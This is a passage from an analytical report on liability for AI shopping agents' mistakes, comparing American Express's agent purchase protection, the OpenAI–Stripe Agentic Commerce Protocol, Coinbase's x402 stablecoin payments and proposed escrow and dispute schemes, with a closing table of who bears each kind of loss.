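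If the shop accepts returns, American Express may owe very little. Suppose the shop refunds the price minus a $12 restocking fee, and the cardholder pays $8 for postage. She could claim that $20 as a reasonable charge that the error caused.

Ideally, a payment that exceeds an agent's budget would be blocked. Gebb said in April that if an agent accidentally overspent, American Express would approve the payment and then reimburse the cardholder. That is hard to reconcile with a system that checks the limits before it releases a payment credential. He may have meant cases where the final price changes after the check.

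If the instruction is "running shoes, size 42, under 150 dollars" and the agent pays 120 dollars for road shoes when the user wanted trail shoes, the purchase still matches the record. This is an error within limits, so the promise almost certainly doesn't cover it. The word "include" in the definition leaves a little room for other kinds of error. But Gebb says that a user who just dislikes what the agent bought would not qualify, and the company warns in its terms that it may refuse claims where the instruction used words such as "best" or "really nice".

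Many real instructions will fall between these two. Gebb mentions a user who asks for supplies for a three-year-old's unicorn-themed birthday party, an order that might include ten items (Digital Commerce 360 (2026)). Plates with dinosaurs on them would be an obvious mistake, but nobody could prove that ugly balloons were one. If a user asks for "the best trail shoes under 130 dollars" and the agent pays 160, the price limit can be verified even though "best" can't. A reasonable reviewer would accept that claim, and the published wording permits but doesn't require this.

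It is also unclear whether the promise covers errors that the user approved. A user might ask for a specific pair of shoes, then tap "confirm" on a cart that contains the wrong pair. Her original instruction supports a claim, but American Express could treat her approval of the cart as a newer instruction that replaced it. This could affect many people, because early products such as ChatGPT Wallet ask the user to approve each purchase.

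The promise would not cover a purchase made by a hijacked agent. American Express would treat the purchase as fraud, according to Mușat (2026) in *American Express's ACE Developer Kit*. This is probably better for the user, because she wouldn't have to show that the purchase departed from a recorded instruction or try to return anything first.

### Why American Express can make this offer

Unlike Visa and Mastercard, American Express is often the issuer, the network and the acquirer at once. When it credits a cardholder, it can take the money back from the merchant or bear the loss itself, without negotiating with another bank. It can also directly ask the merchant what it sold and the cardholder what she received. This may explain why American Express makes the promise, and why the promise applies only to cards it issues.

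American Express's three roles make the promise easier to carry out, but any issuer could refund its own customers for an agent's mistakes. A bank that issues Visa cards would find it harder to recover the money, and would rely on Visa to register the agents and hold the instructions. JPMorgan Chase blocks agents that customers have given their card (PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026)). American Express doesn't promise to cover those agents' purchases either, so the two policies don't conflict.

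### Who finally pays

Gebb has said that American Express is "taking on that risk" to help the market develop. If neither the cardholder nor the merchant made a mistake, the company intends to stand behind both. Mușat adds that merchants would be protected from chargebacks when the agent was at fault.

Merchants still bear part of the cost, because the user has to attempt a return first. A shop with a generous returns policy takes back the unwanted shoes, loses the sale and handles the parcel, while a shop that sells everything as final keeps its 120 dollars and American Express pays. The promise therefore slightly favors shops that refuse returns.

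Neither the announcement nor the protection terms mention making the agent provider pay for the loss it caused. American Express has a direct contract with developers, since anyone who uses its programming interfaces accepts its developer portal terms (American Express, 2026). It could use such a contract to require reimbursement. It could also refuse to register agents with a poor record, and Gebb says the company is preparing to track how different types of agent perform. If American Express absorbs the refunds and takes neither step, providers will have little financial reason to prevent mistakes.

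When Fortune asked what the protection would cost, Gebb answered that agents will improve and that confident users will bring more transactions to the network (Kubinec (2026), in *American Express releases tools to build AI payments*). The cost depends heavily on the error rate. Suppose American Express kept 2 dollars from each 120-dollar purchase, a figure invented for illustration. One full refund would use up its earnings from 60 purchases, so it would lose money if more than about 1.7% of purchases were fully refunded.

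Current agents may be far less reliable than that. Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026) describes a test of 22 models on shopping tasks, which Visa published in November. The agents failed about 43% of the runs. In more than half of those failures, or over one in five of all runs, they bought a product that didn't meet the customer's requirements. Live purchases could go much better, because users often approve the cart and American Express can choose which agents to register. The company would also pay in full only when the shop refuses a return. Still, the test helps explain why the promise has narrow conditions.

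Covering agent errors should cost American Express little at first. Agents make only 0.4% of online purchases worldwide, according to Bain research cited on the same page, and Infobae reports that American Express has not yet seen a rise in disputes linked to agents. The promise will be harder to keep if agents become popular before they become reliable.

### A promise that the company can change

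The promise is limited as recourse because American Express reserves the right to change the terms at any time and to suspend or limit agent purchases. In its announcement, the company also classes the plans as forward-looking statements and warns that actual results may differ. Gebb told Mușat that the company isn't redefining the underlying liability model, so the promise creates no general rule that users could rely on with other cards. If American Express withdrew the protection while a claim was pending, the user could argue that the terms on the day of purchase should apply, but the published list doesn't guarantee that they would.

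American Express would also be judging claims against itself. It has a commercial reason to be generous while it is trying to attract users, but a reason to read instructions strictly if refunds become expensive. The company could make the promise much more dependable by including a fixed deadline, published reasons for refusals and some form of appeal in the full terms.

Users are also limited in which agents they can choose. According to Slashdot, American Express told customers in late November that agents using customers' login details to sign in to their accounts might no longer be able to connect. That is sensible security, but someone who prefers an unregistered agent, or builds their own, has to rely on the ordinary law.

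Defenders of the promise can reply that zero liability also began as a network promise that went beyond the law. It is still a private policy, but most cardholders now expect it, and a bank that dropped it would probably lose customers. Protection against agent errors could spread the same way if people chose their cards partly for it, which is a good reason not to dismiss the offer merely because no statute requires it.

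American Express's promise could cost it far more per claim than zero liability cost American credit card issuers. The law already capped a cardholder's liability for unauthorized charges at 50 dollars, so zero liability cost issuers at most another 50 dollars per claim. When an agent overspends, the law may leave the user liable for the whole payment, so on a 2,000-dollar holiday booking American Express would give up the full 2,000 dollars. This makes the promise more valuable to users, but it also gives competitors less reason to copy it and American Express more reason to narrow it later. Visa has so far made cardholders responsible for what their agents do.

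## The OpenAI and Stripe checkout protocol

OpenAI and the payment processor Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) on 29 September 2025. Under ACP, an AI assistant finds a product and prepares the order, but the user presses the "Buy" button herself. Purchases should rarely exceed her spending limit, because she sees the price before she pays. The typical mistake is an incorrect order that the user approved.

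OpenAI first used the protocol for Instant Checkout, which let American ChatGPT users buy single items from Etsy sellers and Shopify merchants without leaving the chat, according to MacRumors' *You Can Now Buy Stuff Directly in ChatGPT* (2025). OpenAI withdrew the feature after about five months, but the protocol remains in use.

### A 4.30-dollar order, message by message

The first release consisted of one specification for checkout and another for payment, as the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Changelog* (2025) records. OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec* organises each purchase around a checkout session, a record of the order that the shop keeps and ChatGPT displays. The sample order is for one item at 3 dollars, and goes roughly as follows:

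1. ChatGPT sends the shop an item number, a quantity of one and the delivery address.
2. The shop replies with a cart: 3.00 dollars for the item, 0.30 for tax and 1.00 for standard delivery, or 4.30 in total. It also offers express delivery for 5 dollars.
3. If the user picks express delivery, ChatGPT passes on her choice and the shop returns a new total of 8.30. Here she stays with standard delivery.
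4. She clicks "Buy".
5. OpenAI sends her card details to the shop's payment processor, with limits on their use. The processor returns a payment token.
6. ChatGPT gives the shop the token, along with her name, email address and billing address.
7. The shop accepts or declines the order. If it accepts, it charges the card through its processor and returns an order number and a link to a page with the order's details.
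8. The shop later tells ChatGPT when it has shipped, cancelled or refunded the order.

OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* ties the token to one merchant, one checkout session, a maximum amount and an expiry time. The only permitted type is "one_time", so the shop can't keep the token for later orders. The shop can't charge more than the maximum OpenAI sets, and a thief who copies the token can't spend it at another shop. Stripe's version, the Shared Payment Token, was the first to follow the specification.

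### A click instead of a signature

Under ACP, the user does not sign a mandate. She authorises the purchase with a click, and the evidence of that click consists of OpenAI's records and the shop's copy of the session.

OpenAI signs each message it sends to the shop and includes a timestamp and a unique number, so the shop can show that an order came from OpenAI. The signature doesn't prove that the user clicked to place the order. The signed message resembles the kind of AP2 mandate that an agent provider signs on a user's behalf after getting their consent. If the user denies placing the order, the shop needs OpenAI's login or click records, but the checkout specification has no message for requesting them.

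The checkout session is good evidence of what the buyer agreed to pay, since it contains the price, tax, delivery charge and total. It is much weaker evidence of what she thought she was buying, because OpenAI's specification identifies an item only by its number and quantity, leaving out the description that ChatGPT showed her.

The shop also loses some of its usual evidence against false fraud claims. OpenAI's checkout messages have no field for the user's IP address or device, which Visa's Compelling Evidence 3.0 compares with those from earlier purchases. The payment processor does receive scores for risks such as card testing, in which thieves try out stolen card numbers. A score may help in deciding whether to accept a payment, but it is unlikely to persuade an issuer months later that a particular customer made the purchase.

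The shop can instead protect itself by returning an error that requires a 3-D Secure check before the order goes ahead. The user is there to answer the issuer's challenge.

Later versions don't appear to support purchases without confirmation, although the Agentic Commerce Protocol website advertises subscriptions and "asynchronous purchases", which might suggest buying in the user's absence. OpenAI's payment specification permits only single-use tokens, and under its checkout specification, a session is completed once the customer clicks "Buy". Proposals in the protocol's code repository concern matters such as discounts and the handling of payment methods.

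xpay's *ACP*, a payment vendor's guide, lists the version of 17 April 2026 as the stable one. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* links to the same version and describes delegated authentication, which lets an agent act for a buyer in her dealings with a business. This might allow an agent to use her account at a shop, but permission to use an account is different from an instruction to buy trail shoes for under 130 dollars. Stripe's list of features includes no record of such limits. sysdesign-wiki, a reference site on software systems, likewise describes the protocol as one for human buyers.

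### The merchant of record

Under ACP, the shop is the merchant of record, the business that officially sells to the customer, charges her card and is responsible for the payment. OpenAI's payment specification leaves settlement, refunds, chargebacks and legal compliance to the merchant and its processor. Stripe's *Handle orders from agents* tells sellers to manage refunds and disputes with the tools they already use.

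This arrangement benefits the user. The shop charges her card directly, so she keeps her ordinary rights against a merchant that sends nothing or sends defective goods. She also knows whom to contact. Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout* (2026) reports that retailers using Instant Checkout handled delivery, returns and customer support themselves.

OpenAI's remaining duties are to show the cart correctly, pass on the card details and set the token's limits. Stripe, when it is the processor, has to enforce those limits and move the money. Either company could cause a loss by doing its part badly, but the protocol includes no procedure for making that company pay.

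The protocol also gives OpenAI little information about disputes. A shop's updates to ChatGPT report refunds, either to the original payment method or as store credit, but have no category for chargebacks. If ChatGPT misdescribed a product and 50 buyers disputed the charges with their banks, OpenAI wouldn't learn of the pattern from the protocol's messages alone. A shop can protect itself by declining orders from a particular agent.

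### Stripe's and OpenAI's terms

The contracts related to the protocol mostly confirm this division. Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2026) apply to people who pay with Link, its digital wallet. OpenAI (2026) has separate terms for merchants that supply product listings.

| Subject | Stripe's consumer terms, effective 20 October 2026 | OpenAI's merchant terms, published 3 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
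| Mistakes | Link Agentic Terms, section 6: the user is responsible for her agent's purchases | Section 4: the merchant guarantees that its listing is complete, correct and current |
| Refunds | Section 15: the merchant's policy applies to purchases on AI platforms | No rule on refunds |
| Liability cap | Section 11: 200 dollars or, if applicable and greater, the amount paid for the order | Section 5: 1,000 dollars for OpenAI |
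| Claims about others' conduct | Section 10: the user releases Stripe from claims about third-party platforms | Section 6: the merchant covers OpenAI's losses from claims related to the listing |
| Arbitration | Section 2: individual arbitration for US users, with no class actions | Section 10: individual arbitration in San Francisco, with the winner's reasonable expenses reimbursed |

Stripe's liability cap is subject to consumer law. Its other documents for merchants also limit its responsibility. The *Link Terms* make the merchant solely responsible for resolving disputes with customers, unless product-specific terms provide otherwise. They also disclaim Stripe's responsibility for platforms that offer Link. Under section 1.3 of its general agreement with merchants, Stripe has no obligation to support their customers.

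A user who clicks "Buy" in an AI assistant and pays with Link is covered by section 15 of the consumer terms. If she instead connects an agent to her Link account, the stricter Link Agentic Terms also apply. Under section 6 of those terms, connecting the agent authorises its purchases even when they result from "bugs, hallucinations and/or misinterpretations" or differ from her instructions. The only exception is a technical failure by Stripe. If she tells the agent to spend 100 dollars and it pays 120, the payment is still authorised, at least between her and Stripe.

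The clause goes further than Visa's general rule on cardholder responsibility because it lists the errors users worry about most. Like Visa's rule, it can't override statute, though her bank might cite it as evidence of the agent's authority.

Section 4 of the Link Agentic Terms makes the buyer responsible for approving each "Spend Request", which the terms define only as an amount of money. The buyer might therefore approve $120 without approving a particular pair of shoes. The buyer has to approve a request only "to the extent required", so the terms may allow some purchases without approval.

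Under section 7, Stripe may charge the buyer's card and use a separate payment method to buy from the shop. A chargeback would then presumably reach Stripe before the shop. An American buyer who pays by credit card should keep the right to dispute undelivered goods if Stripe charges the exact amount at the time of purchase, but this arrangement is more complicated than paying the shop directly.

Link will consider refunds for duplicate charges, fraud, charges made after the user disconnected the agent, and charges made without the user's biometric approval. It refunds at most $500 per transaction, so a user charged twice for an agent's $800 bicycle purchase could still be $300 short. Link won't review claims that the agent chose the wrong product or merchant, and tells users to contact the agent platform instead.

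Link accepts requests for 120 days after the transaction, but only if the buyer has not already disputed the payment with her bank. If she tries Link first, she still has to meet the bank's deadline for disputes, which under Visa's rules is usually also 120 days. American users may also have insurance through Link, though Stripe's *Link Purchase Protections* disclaim any duty to pay if the insurer refuses.

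### When ChatGPT describes the shoes wrongly

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT for waterproof trail shoes. A shop's listing accurately describes a pair as water-resistant, but ChatGPT's summary calls them waterproof. The user approves the $120 purchase, the shop sends the pair it listed, and the shoes let in water on the first walk.

The buyer can't honestly claim fraud under Visa's condition 10.4 or Mastercard's code 4837, because she clicked "Buy" and knew the price. The closest grounds are Visa's 13.3 and Mastercard's 4853, which cover goods that don't match their description, but it is hard to say whose description counts. The shop can produce its accurate listing, but she can answer that she saw only the description in the chat, and that the shop had chosen to sell there.

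OpenAI's merchant terms give the customer some support. Under section 3, merchants license OpenAI to modify and display their content, so the shop accepted that customers might see an altered version of its listing. But under section 11, the terms do not make either company the other's agent, and OpenAI's *Key concepts* describes ChatGPT as acting as "the customer's AI agent". On that view, the customer's own agent made the error.

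The buyer never signed the merchant terms, so the labels in those terms shouldn't decide her case. But the shop has the simpler argument, and no dispute ground strictly fits. An issuer might still file the dispute under "not as described", and she could win if the shop doesn't respond. American law also gives her a right to dispute credit card purchases that the merchant didn't deliver "as agreed", but the same problem arises there because the shop will say it agreed to sell water-resistant shoes.

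To prove what ChatGPT told her, she would need the conversation itself, since neither the checkout session nor the shop's listing contains the summary.

If the shop had written "waterproof" in its own listing, the complaint would easily fit 13.3, and the shop would have broken its guarantee to OpenAI under section 4. So two users could read the same false sentence in ChatGPT and get different results depending on which company introduced the mistake, which neither user could tell from the chat alone.

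If the shop refunds her, it will struggle to recover the money from OpenAI. Suppose the shop sold 50 pairs because of the wrong summary and refunded each buyer 120 dollars. It would have refunded 6,000 dollars, but OpenAI's liability is capped at 1,000 dollars. The shop would also have to arbitrate individually in San Francisco and pay OpenAI's reasonable expenses if it lost, so most small shops would presumably bear the loss themselves.

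The indemnity in section 6 could make this worse, because it requires the merchant to cover OpenAI for claims "arising out of or related to Merchant Content". A user suing OpenAI would face the general difficulties of suing an agent provider. If a user did sue over ChatGPT's summary of a listing, OpenAI could argue that the complaint relates to the listing itself. The merchant would reply that its listing was correct and that ChatGPT caused the claim. The merchant's position seems fairer, but the indemnity is worded so broadly that the merchant might still lose.

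### The end of Instant Checkout

OpenAI removed Instant Checkout on 4 March 2026, "at least for now", according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. Few merchants had joined. The day before, Shopify's president told investors that only around a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from 'Instant Checkout' ChatGPT feature months after launch*. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Pivots From Instant Checkout to an App-Based Shopping Model Inside ChatGPT* (2026) puts the buy button's conversion rate below 1%, compared with an industry average of 3 to 4%.

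An OpenAI spokesperson said that Instant Checkout was "transitioning to apps", as quoted in The Keyword's *OpenAI drops plan for direct checkout inside ChatGPT*. Customers would pay in the merchant's app within ChatGPT or on the merchant's website, according to Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In "Agentic Commerce" Just Pulled Back*. In mid-March only Instacart, the grocery delivery company, offered direct checkout in such an app. Walmart planned to bring its shopping assistant to ChatGPT, while Shopify said it would not build an app.

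The change probably reduces disputes over wrong summaries. A buyer who pays in the shop's app or on its website can read the shop's own description first, and the shop can collect its usual evidence about her device. But if the chat said "waterproof" and she doesn't notice that the shop's description says "water-resistant", she can no longer argue that the chat gave her the only description available.

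By late September, OpenAI's *Commerce policies* (2026) described its shopping features as helping people discover products and connect with merchants. The policies exclude some travel services with high chargeback risk, including cruise tickets and charter flights. This rules out some purchases that would be hard to undo. OpenAI returned to payments in November with ChatGPT Wallet, but it is unclear whether the wallet uses ACP.

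The protocol has spread beyond ChatGPT. In November 2026, Stripe's documentation named Meta as a co-creator alongside Stripe and OpenAI. Among other payment processors, Adyen runs ACP checkout sessions, and Checkout.com's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* describes payment tokens with the same limits on merchant, amount and time. Stripe also sells a package that helps businesses sell through several AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *Stripe Introduces Agentic Commerce Suite for Brands and eCommerce Platforms*. The package supports both ACP and Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, so a shop can receive orders from several assistants, each of which may describe the shop's products differently.

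## x402 and payments that cannot be reversed

Every scheme so far can fall back on the card networks' dispute procedure, even where that procedure fits agents badly. Coinbase's x402 usually cannot, because the agent pays in stablecoins, which are tokens meant to stay worth one unit of a currency. x402 mostly uses USDC, a dollar stablecoin issued by the company Circle. Circle's *Refund Protocol* (2025) compares stablecoin payments to cash because they only move value from one party to another.

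Coinbase designed x402 mainly for software that buys data and computing in tiny amounts. *x402* (Reppel, Caspers and colleagues, 2025) lists prices such as 2 cents for a stock quote and half a cent for classifying an image. Supporters also expect it to be used for ordinary shopping. *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions* (Allen, Whiteside and colleagues) gives the example of an assistant that buys Halloween costume accessories from several merchants. Coinbase has since handed the protocol to an independent foundation, whose 40 members include Visa, Mastercard and American Express, according to the Linux Foundation (2026).

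### One cent for market data

The name comes from "402 Payment Required", a reply that the web's technical standards had long reserved for payments. The example in *x402 Specification v2* is a request for market data that costs one cent. Combined with the sequence in Coinbase's *x402*, it goes roughly as follows:

1. The agent asks the seller's server for the data.
2. The server answers "402 Payment Required" and states the price, the wallet address to pay and a time limit of 60 seconds.
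3. The agent signs a payment of one cent with its wallet's private key and repeats the request with the signed payment attached.
4. The server usually asks a facilitator, a company that deals with the blockchain for it, to verify the payment. The facilitator checks the signature, the wallet's balance, the amount, the time window and the match with the seller's terms. It also simulates the transfer to see whether it would succeed.
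5. The server prepares the data.
6. The facilitator submits the payment to the blockchain, a shared public ledger, and waits for confirmation. This is settlement.
7. The server delivers the data with a record of the payment.

Sellers can vary this order. In the standard version, the seller is paid just before the agent receives the data, so if the server crashes between those two steps, the seller keeps the payment and the agent gets nothing.

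### What the wallet signature proves

In the specification's example, the agent signs six fields: the paying wallet, the receiving wallet, the amount, the time the payment becomes valid, the time it expires, and a one-time number that prevents reuse. A valid signature proves that someone with the wallet's key approved this transfer. It also stops the seller or the facilitator from taking more than the signed amount.

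None of the six fields names a product or records what the user wanted. The agent's message can include an optional description of the data, but the signature doesn't cover it. The amount check protects only the seller, since it confirms that the payment is high enough, not that the user would have accepted the price. The specification leaves budgets to the agent's software. An AP2 mandate could record the user's limits, but x402 doesn't require one.

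The signature also can't show whether the user approved the purchase herself. As Allen and colleagues explain, a developer can make the agent ask for confirmation before each payment or let it pay automatically.

### Why there is no chargeback

An x402 stablecoin payment can't be reversed once it has settled, according to Coinbase's *FAQ*. The coins go straight from the agent's wallet to the seller's, with no card issuer to hear a complaint and no acquirer to take the money back from. The facilitator never holds the funds, according to Cloudflare, so it can't return them either. A refund is a new payment from the seller, and the basic protocol gives the user no recourse if the seller refuses to send one.

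Instant settlement eliminates chargebacks, so a buyer who receives the wrong data has nobody to decide the dispute with the seller. Reppel and colleagues overstate its effect when they claim that it eliminates "chargebacks and disputes".

The stablecoin transfer, not the 402 message, makes these payments final. Reppel, Roscoe and Nickerson (2025) write in *Introducing x402 V2* that card and bank payments can also fit the x402 format, and a card payment made that way would presumably keep its dispute rights. Eco, a stablecoin company, notes that Visa and Mastercard debit cards funded with stablecoins also carry the networks' chargeback rights. Someone buying something expensive with USDC may therefore be safer spending it through such a card.

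### Freezing coins is not a refund

Circle can block a wallet from sending or receiving USDC, and generally does so to comply with court orders, sanctions and other official demands. A user whose USDC is stolen can go to the police and hope they obtain an order in time, but a buyer who receives the wrong shoes can't require Circle to act.

Even a successful freeze doesn't return her money. The coins stay in the blocked wallet until a court or an authority decides what to do with them. A quick thief will have exchanged them for something else before the freeze.

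The GENIUS Act, the US stablecoin law of July 2025, requires issuers to be able to seize, freeze or destroy coins under a lawful order. Otherwise, it mainly protects the coin's value through full reserves, a published redemption policy and priority for holders if the issuer fails. Redemption, which means exchanging a coin for a dollar, helps the current holder, who is the seller after a purchase.

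The act contains no procedure for disputing a purchase. In early 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed rules to implement it, including rules on reserves, redemption, capital and custody. The proposed rules don't appear to add a right to reverse a payment either.

### The consumer law that may still apply

Whether Regulation E covers an agent's stablecoin wallet is unsettled. It depends on whether stablecoins are "funds" and the wallet is an "account". In January 2025 the CFPB proposed to read "funds" as including stablecoins and "account" as including some wallets that people use for shopping, but it withdrew the proposal that May. A federal judge in New York had already ruled in *Rider v. Uphold HQ* (2023) that cryptocurrency can count as funds, but other courts don't have to follow that ruling.

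The user has the best case against a company that holds the coins for her. If only she or her agent controls the wallet's key, there may be no financial institution to complain to. Even where Regulation E applies, its exclusion for furnished access devices could defeat a claim about the agent's mistakes. She would have a stronger claim if the wallet were hacked.

In the European Union, tokens that track a single official currency count as electronic money, so PSD2's refund rules may apply to a company that transfers them for a customer. These rules would be hard to apply to a wallet that the customer alone manages.

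A shop paid in stablecoins still has legal duties to the buyer. If it delivers nothing, it has broken its contract, and laws against deceptive practices apply to it. European consumers also keep the 14-day right to withdraw from most online purchases, although they usually lose it for digital content once they have agreed to immediate delivery. But these duties are harder to enforce. A card issuer can take the money back from a shop that ignores them, whereas a user who paid in stablecoins has to find the shop and perhaps sue it.

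### Ten dollars and a thousand calls

Finality makes sense for very small payments. If a user puts 10 dollars of USDC in a wallet for an agent that buys market data at one cent a call, the agent can make 1,000 calls. If 30 of them return useless data, she loses 30 cents. A bug that made the agent request the same page ten times a second would lose her the full 10 dollars in 100 seconds.

Any dispute process would cost more to examine a one-cent complaint than the complaint is worth. Reppel and colleagues put a typical card fee at 30 cents plus 2.9%, so the fee on a one-cent call would be about 30 times its price. Coinbase charges a tenth of a cent per payment after the first 1,000 each month, which is 10% of a one-cent sale and leaves very little to fund refunds or investigations. The sensible protection is to keep the balance small and stop using bad sellers.

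A prepaid balance caps the user's loss only if the wallet doesn't refill automatically. If it refills from her bank account, she could lose 10 dollars repeatedly before noticing. Small losses can also add up across users. A seller who cheated 100,000 people out of 30 cents each would take 30,000 dollars, and none of them would have much reason to complain.

### A camera for 480 dollars

The argument is much weaker for a large purchase. Suppose a user loads 500 dollars of USDC into the same kind of wallet and asks the agent to buy a weather-sealed camera. The agent finds one for 480 dollars and pays through x402.

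If the camera never arrives, a card user could ask her issuer to file a non-delivery dispute, but an x402 user can only ask the shop for a refund. If the shop was fake, the blockchain shows which wallet received the 480 dollars but not who owns it. Her loss is still capped, but the cap is now 500 dollars.

If the agent instead chose a camera without weather sealing, and the shop sent exactly what the agent ordered, paying without a card puts her at less of a disadvantage. No card dispute ground clearly covers the agent's mistake, so she mainly depends on the shop's returns policy whether or not she paid by card.

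The shop saves the 14.22 dollars in fees that it would have paid at the card rates above. Even if it passed all of that on to the buyer, she would save only about 3% of the price. If her chance of losing the 480 dollars in a way that a chargeback would have fixed is higher than that, she has made a bad bargain.

### Holding the money in escrow

Coinbase describes escrow as a possible future addition to x402. In escrow, a third party or a program holds the money until the buyer has received the goods or a deadline passes. Some x402 payments already use escrow. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes payments into the escrow of the Agent Commerce Protocol, a marketplace system that is separate from OpenAI and Stripe's similarly named checkout protocol. The escrow later releases the money, minus fees, to the agent that did the work.

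Circle proposed a version in which an arbiter settles disputes but can't steal the money. A smart contract, which is a program on the blockchain, would hold the 480 dollars for the camera for a fixed period. During that period, the shop could refund the buyer, or the arbiter could order a refund to an address the buyer named when she paid. Afterwards, the shop could withdraw the money without anyone's approval. If the camera arrived after the period ended, the buyer would again have no way to force a refund.

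Circle acknowledges several weaknesses. A dishonest arbiter could buy goods through a separate wallet and then refund itself. A buyer who pays through an exchange or converts ordinary dollars may not have an address for refunds. Each payment also costs more to process. The arbiter still has to judge whether the goods were as described, as banks and card networks do in card disputes.

Another design comes from Coinbase and the shopping platform Shopify. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) describes how an "operator" places the buyer's money in escrow and then captures it for the seller, ideally once the seller has delivered. If the operator does nothing before the hold expires, the buyer can reclaim the money herself. This would protect her well against a shop that never ships, provided the operator waits for proof of shipment.

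Once the operator captures a payment, the escrow is empty. *Refund a payment*, a developer guide for Coinbase's blockchain, Base, has the operator supply the money for a refund. Mohammadkhani and colleagues acknowledge that if the operator captures the payment too early, the buyer has to rely on this refund or on a challenge period.

Their own proposal adds rules for matching the escrow's deadlines to the shop's, so that a shop doesn't ship goods once the buyer can reclaim the payment. Their employer, XDC AI, would operate the planned system, and they haven't yet measured a live version.

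### Valid proof and satisfactory performance

Escrow still needs someone to decide who gets the money. *ADRP* (Stone, 2026) proposes an Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol for this. Its premise is that cryptographic proof can show what an agent did without showing that the result satisfied the person it acted for.

ADRP therefore divides disputes into two types. Software decides "cryptographic" disputes, such as whether a signature is valid or whether the agent went outside its recorded limits. Arbitrators decide "semantic" disputes, such as whether the goods were good enough or whether the instruction was ambiguous. In the camera example, software would decide a dispute over a payment of 480 dollars against a signed limit of 450, while arbitrators would decide one over a camera that met every recorded instruction but was useless to the buyer.

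In Stone's example, an agent books a 250-dollar hotel room in Portland, Maine, when the buyer meant Portland, Oregon. The mandate said only "Portland". A panel gives the buyer 175 dollars and the seller 75. The buyer also loses half of a 25-dollar filing fee, so the mistake costs her 87.50 dollars. She loses less than the full price, but the hotel gives up most of its payment for a room it described correctly, and the company behind the agent pays nothing.

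For a 480-dollar purchase in ADRP's middle tier, the buyer would have 72 hours to file a dispute and would pay a 48-dollar fee, refunded if she won. A panel of AI arbitrators would normally decide within four hours. The lowest tier, for instant payments, allows no disputes, so one-cent calls would be final even under this proposal.

ADRP is an individual Internet-Draft that Stone submitted to the IETF, not an adopted standard. Anyone may submit such a draft, and the September 2026 version expires on 8 March 2027. ADRP's first version covers only disputes between American businesses, so the person who bought the camera for herself couldn't use it. *x402-refund-receipt* (Hopley, 2026), another individual draft, would only record that a seller had granted or refused a refund.

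## The same failed purchases compared across the schemes

A user who loses 480 dollars on a camera may get all of it back or none of it, depending on how her agent paid and what went wrong. Suppose an American wants a camera for a trip, and the purchase fails in one of five ways:

- In the approved error, she asks for a weather-sealed camera, the agent puts an unsealed one in the cart, and she approves it.
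- In the limit breach, she sets a limit of 400 dollars and the agent, acting alone, pays 480.
- In the error within limits, she asks for "a camera under 500 dollars" and the agent buys a camera body without a lens. She doesn't own one, so she can't take a single picture.
- In the hijacking, a criminal logs in to her agent account and has a camera sent to his own address.
- In the non-delivery, the agent orders the right camera and the shop never sends it.

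The table assumes that the card payments use a network's agentic token and that the shop won't take the camera back voluntarily. S marks a point that a published rule or law settles, I marks an inference from existing rules, and U marks what is still unknown. AP2 has no rows because it doesn't reimburse losses. Its mandates are evidence that can accompany a card or stablecoin payment.

At an OpenAI checkout such as ChatGPT Wallet, the user approves every cart and the payment goes through her card network. If the agent exceeded her limits or made an error within them, she would still have approved the cart. Both failures would therefore count as approved errors, so the table has no separate row for either at this checkout.

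| Failure | How she paid | Who probably bears the loss | Ground for dispute | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved error | Visa or Mastercard credit | User (I) | "Not as described" fits badly (I) | The cart she approved (I) |
| | Visa or Mastercard debit | User (I) | The same network ground, and none under Regulation E (I) | The cart she approved (I) |
| | American Express credit | American Express or the user (U) | Agent Purchase Protection, once it starts (U) | Her first instruction, compared with the cart (U) |
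| | OpenAI checkout | As for the card she used (I) | As for the card she used (I) | The approval record, and the chat if ChatGPT misdescribed the camera (I) |
| | x402 | User (I) | None in the protocol (S) | The shop's returns policy (I) |
| Limit breach | Visa credit | User or issuer (U) | Condition 10.4, for fraud (I) | The recorded limit, and her acceptance of responsibility for the agent (I) |
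| | Mastercard credit | User or issuer (U) | Code 4837, for unauthorised payments (I) | The recorded limit (I) |
| | Visa or Mastercard debit | User (I) | The same codes, but probably not Regulation E (I) | That she gave the agent her card (I) |
| | American Express credit | American Express, once its protection starts (I) | Agent Purchase Protection (I) | The instruction she approved (I) |
| | x402 | User (I) | None in the protocol (S) | The agent's own records, since the wallet signature omits her limit (I) |
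| Error within limits | Visa or Mastercard credit | User (I) | None fits; "not as described" is the nearest (I) | The instruction and the shop's listing, both of which match the purchase (I) |
| | Visa or Mastercard debit | User (I) | The same network ground, and none under Regulation E (I) | The same records (I) |
| | American Express credit | User (I) | Probably outside the protection (I) | The instruction she approved (I) |
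| | x402 | User (I) | None in the protocol (S) | The shop's returns policy (I) |
| Hijacking | Visa or Mastercard credit | Issuer, or the merchant if nobody authenticated the payment (I) | Condition 10.4 or code 4837 (S) | Login and device records (I) |
| | Visa or Mastercard debit | The same, though the user may bear a share if she reports late (I) | The same codes and Regulation E (S) | Login records and the date of her report (I) |
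| | American Express credit | American Express or the merchant (I) | An ordinary fraud claim (I) | Login and device records (I) |
| | OpenAI checkout | As for the card she used (I) | As for the card she used (I) | The record of the Face ID or fingerprint check (I) |
| | x402 | User, unless a company holds her coins (U) | Regulation E, if it covers the wallet (U) | Who controlled the wallet's key (I) |
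| Non-delivery | Any of these credit cards, including at an OpenAI checkout | Merchant, or its acquirer if the merchant has vanished (S) | The network's non-delivery ground and Regulation Z (S) | Proof of delivery (S) |
| | Visa or Mastercard debit | The same (S) | The network's non-delivery ground (S) | Proof of delivery (S) |
| | x402 | User, unless she can find and sue the shop (I) | None in the protocol (S) | Proof of delivery, if the case reaches court (I) |

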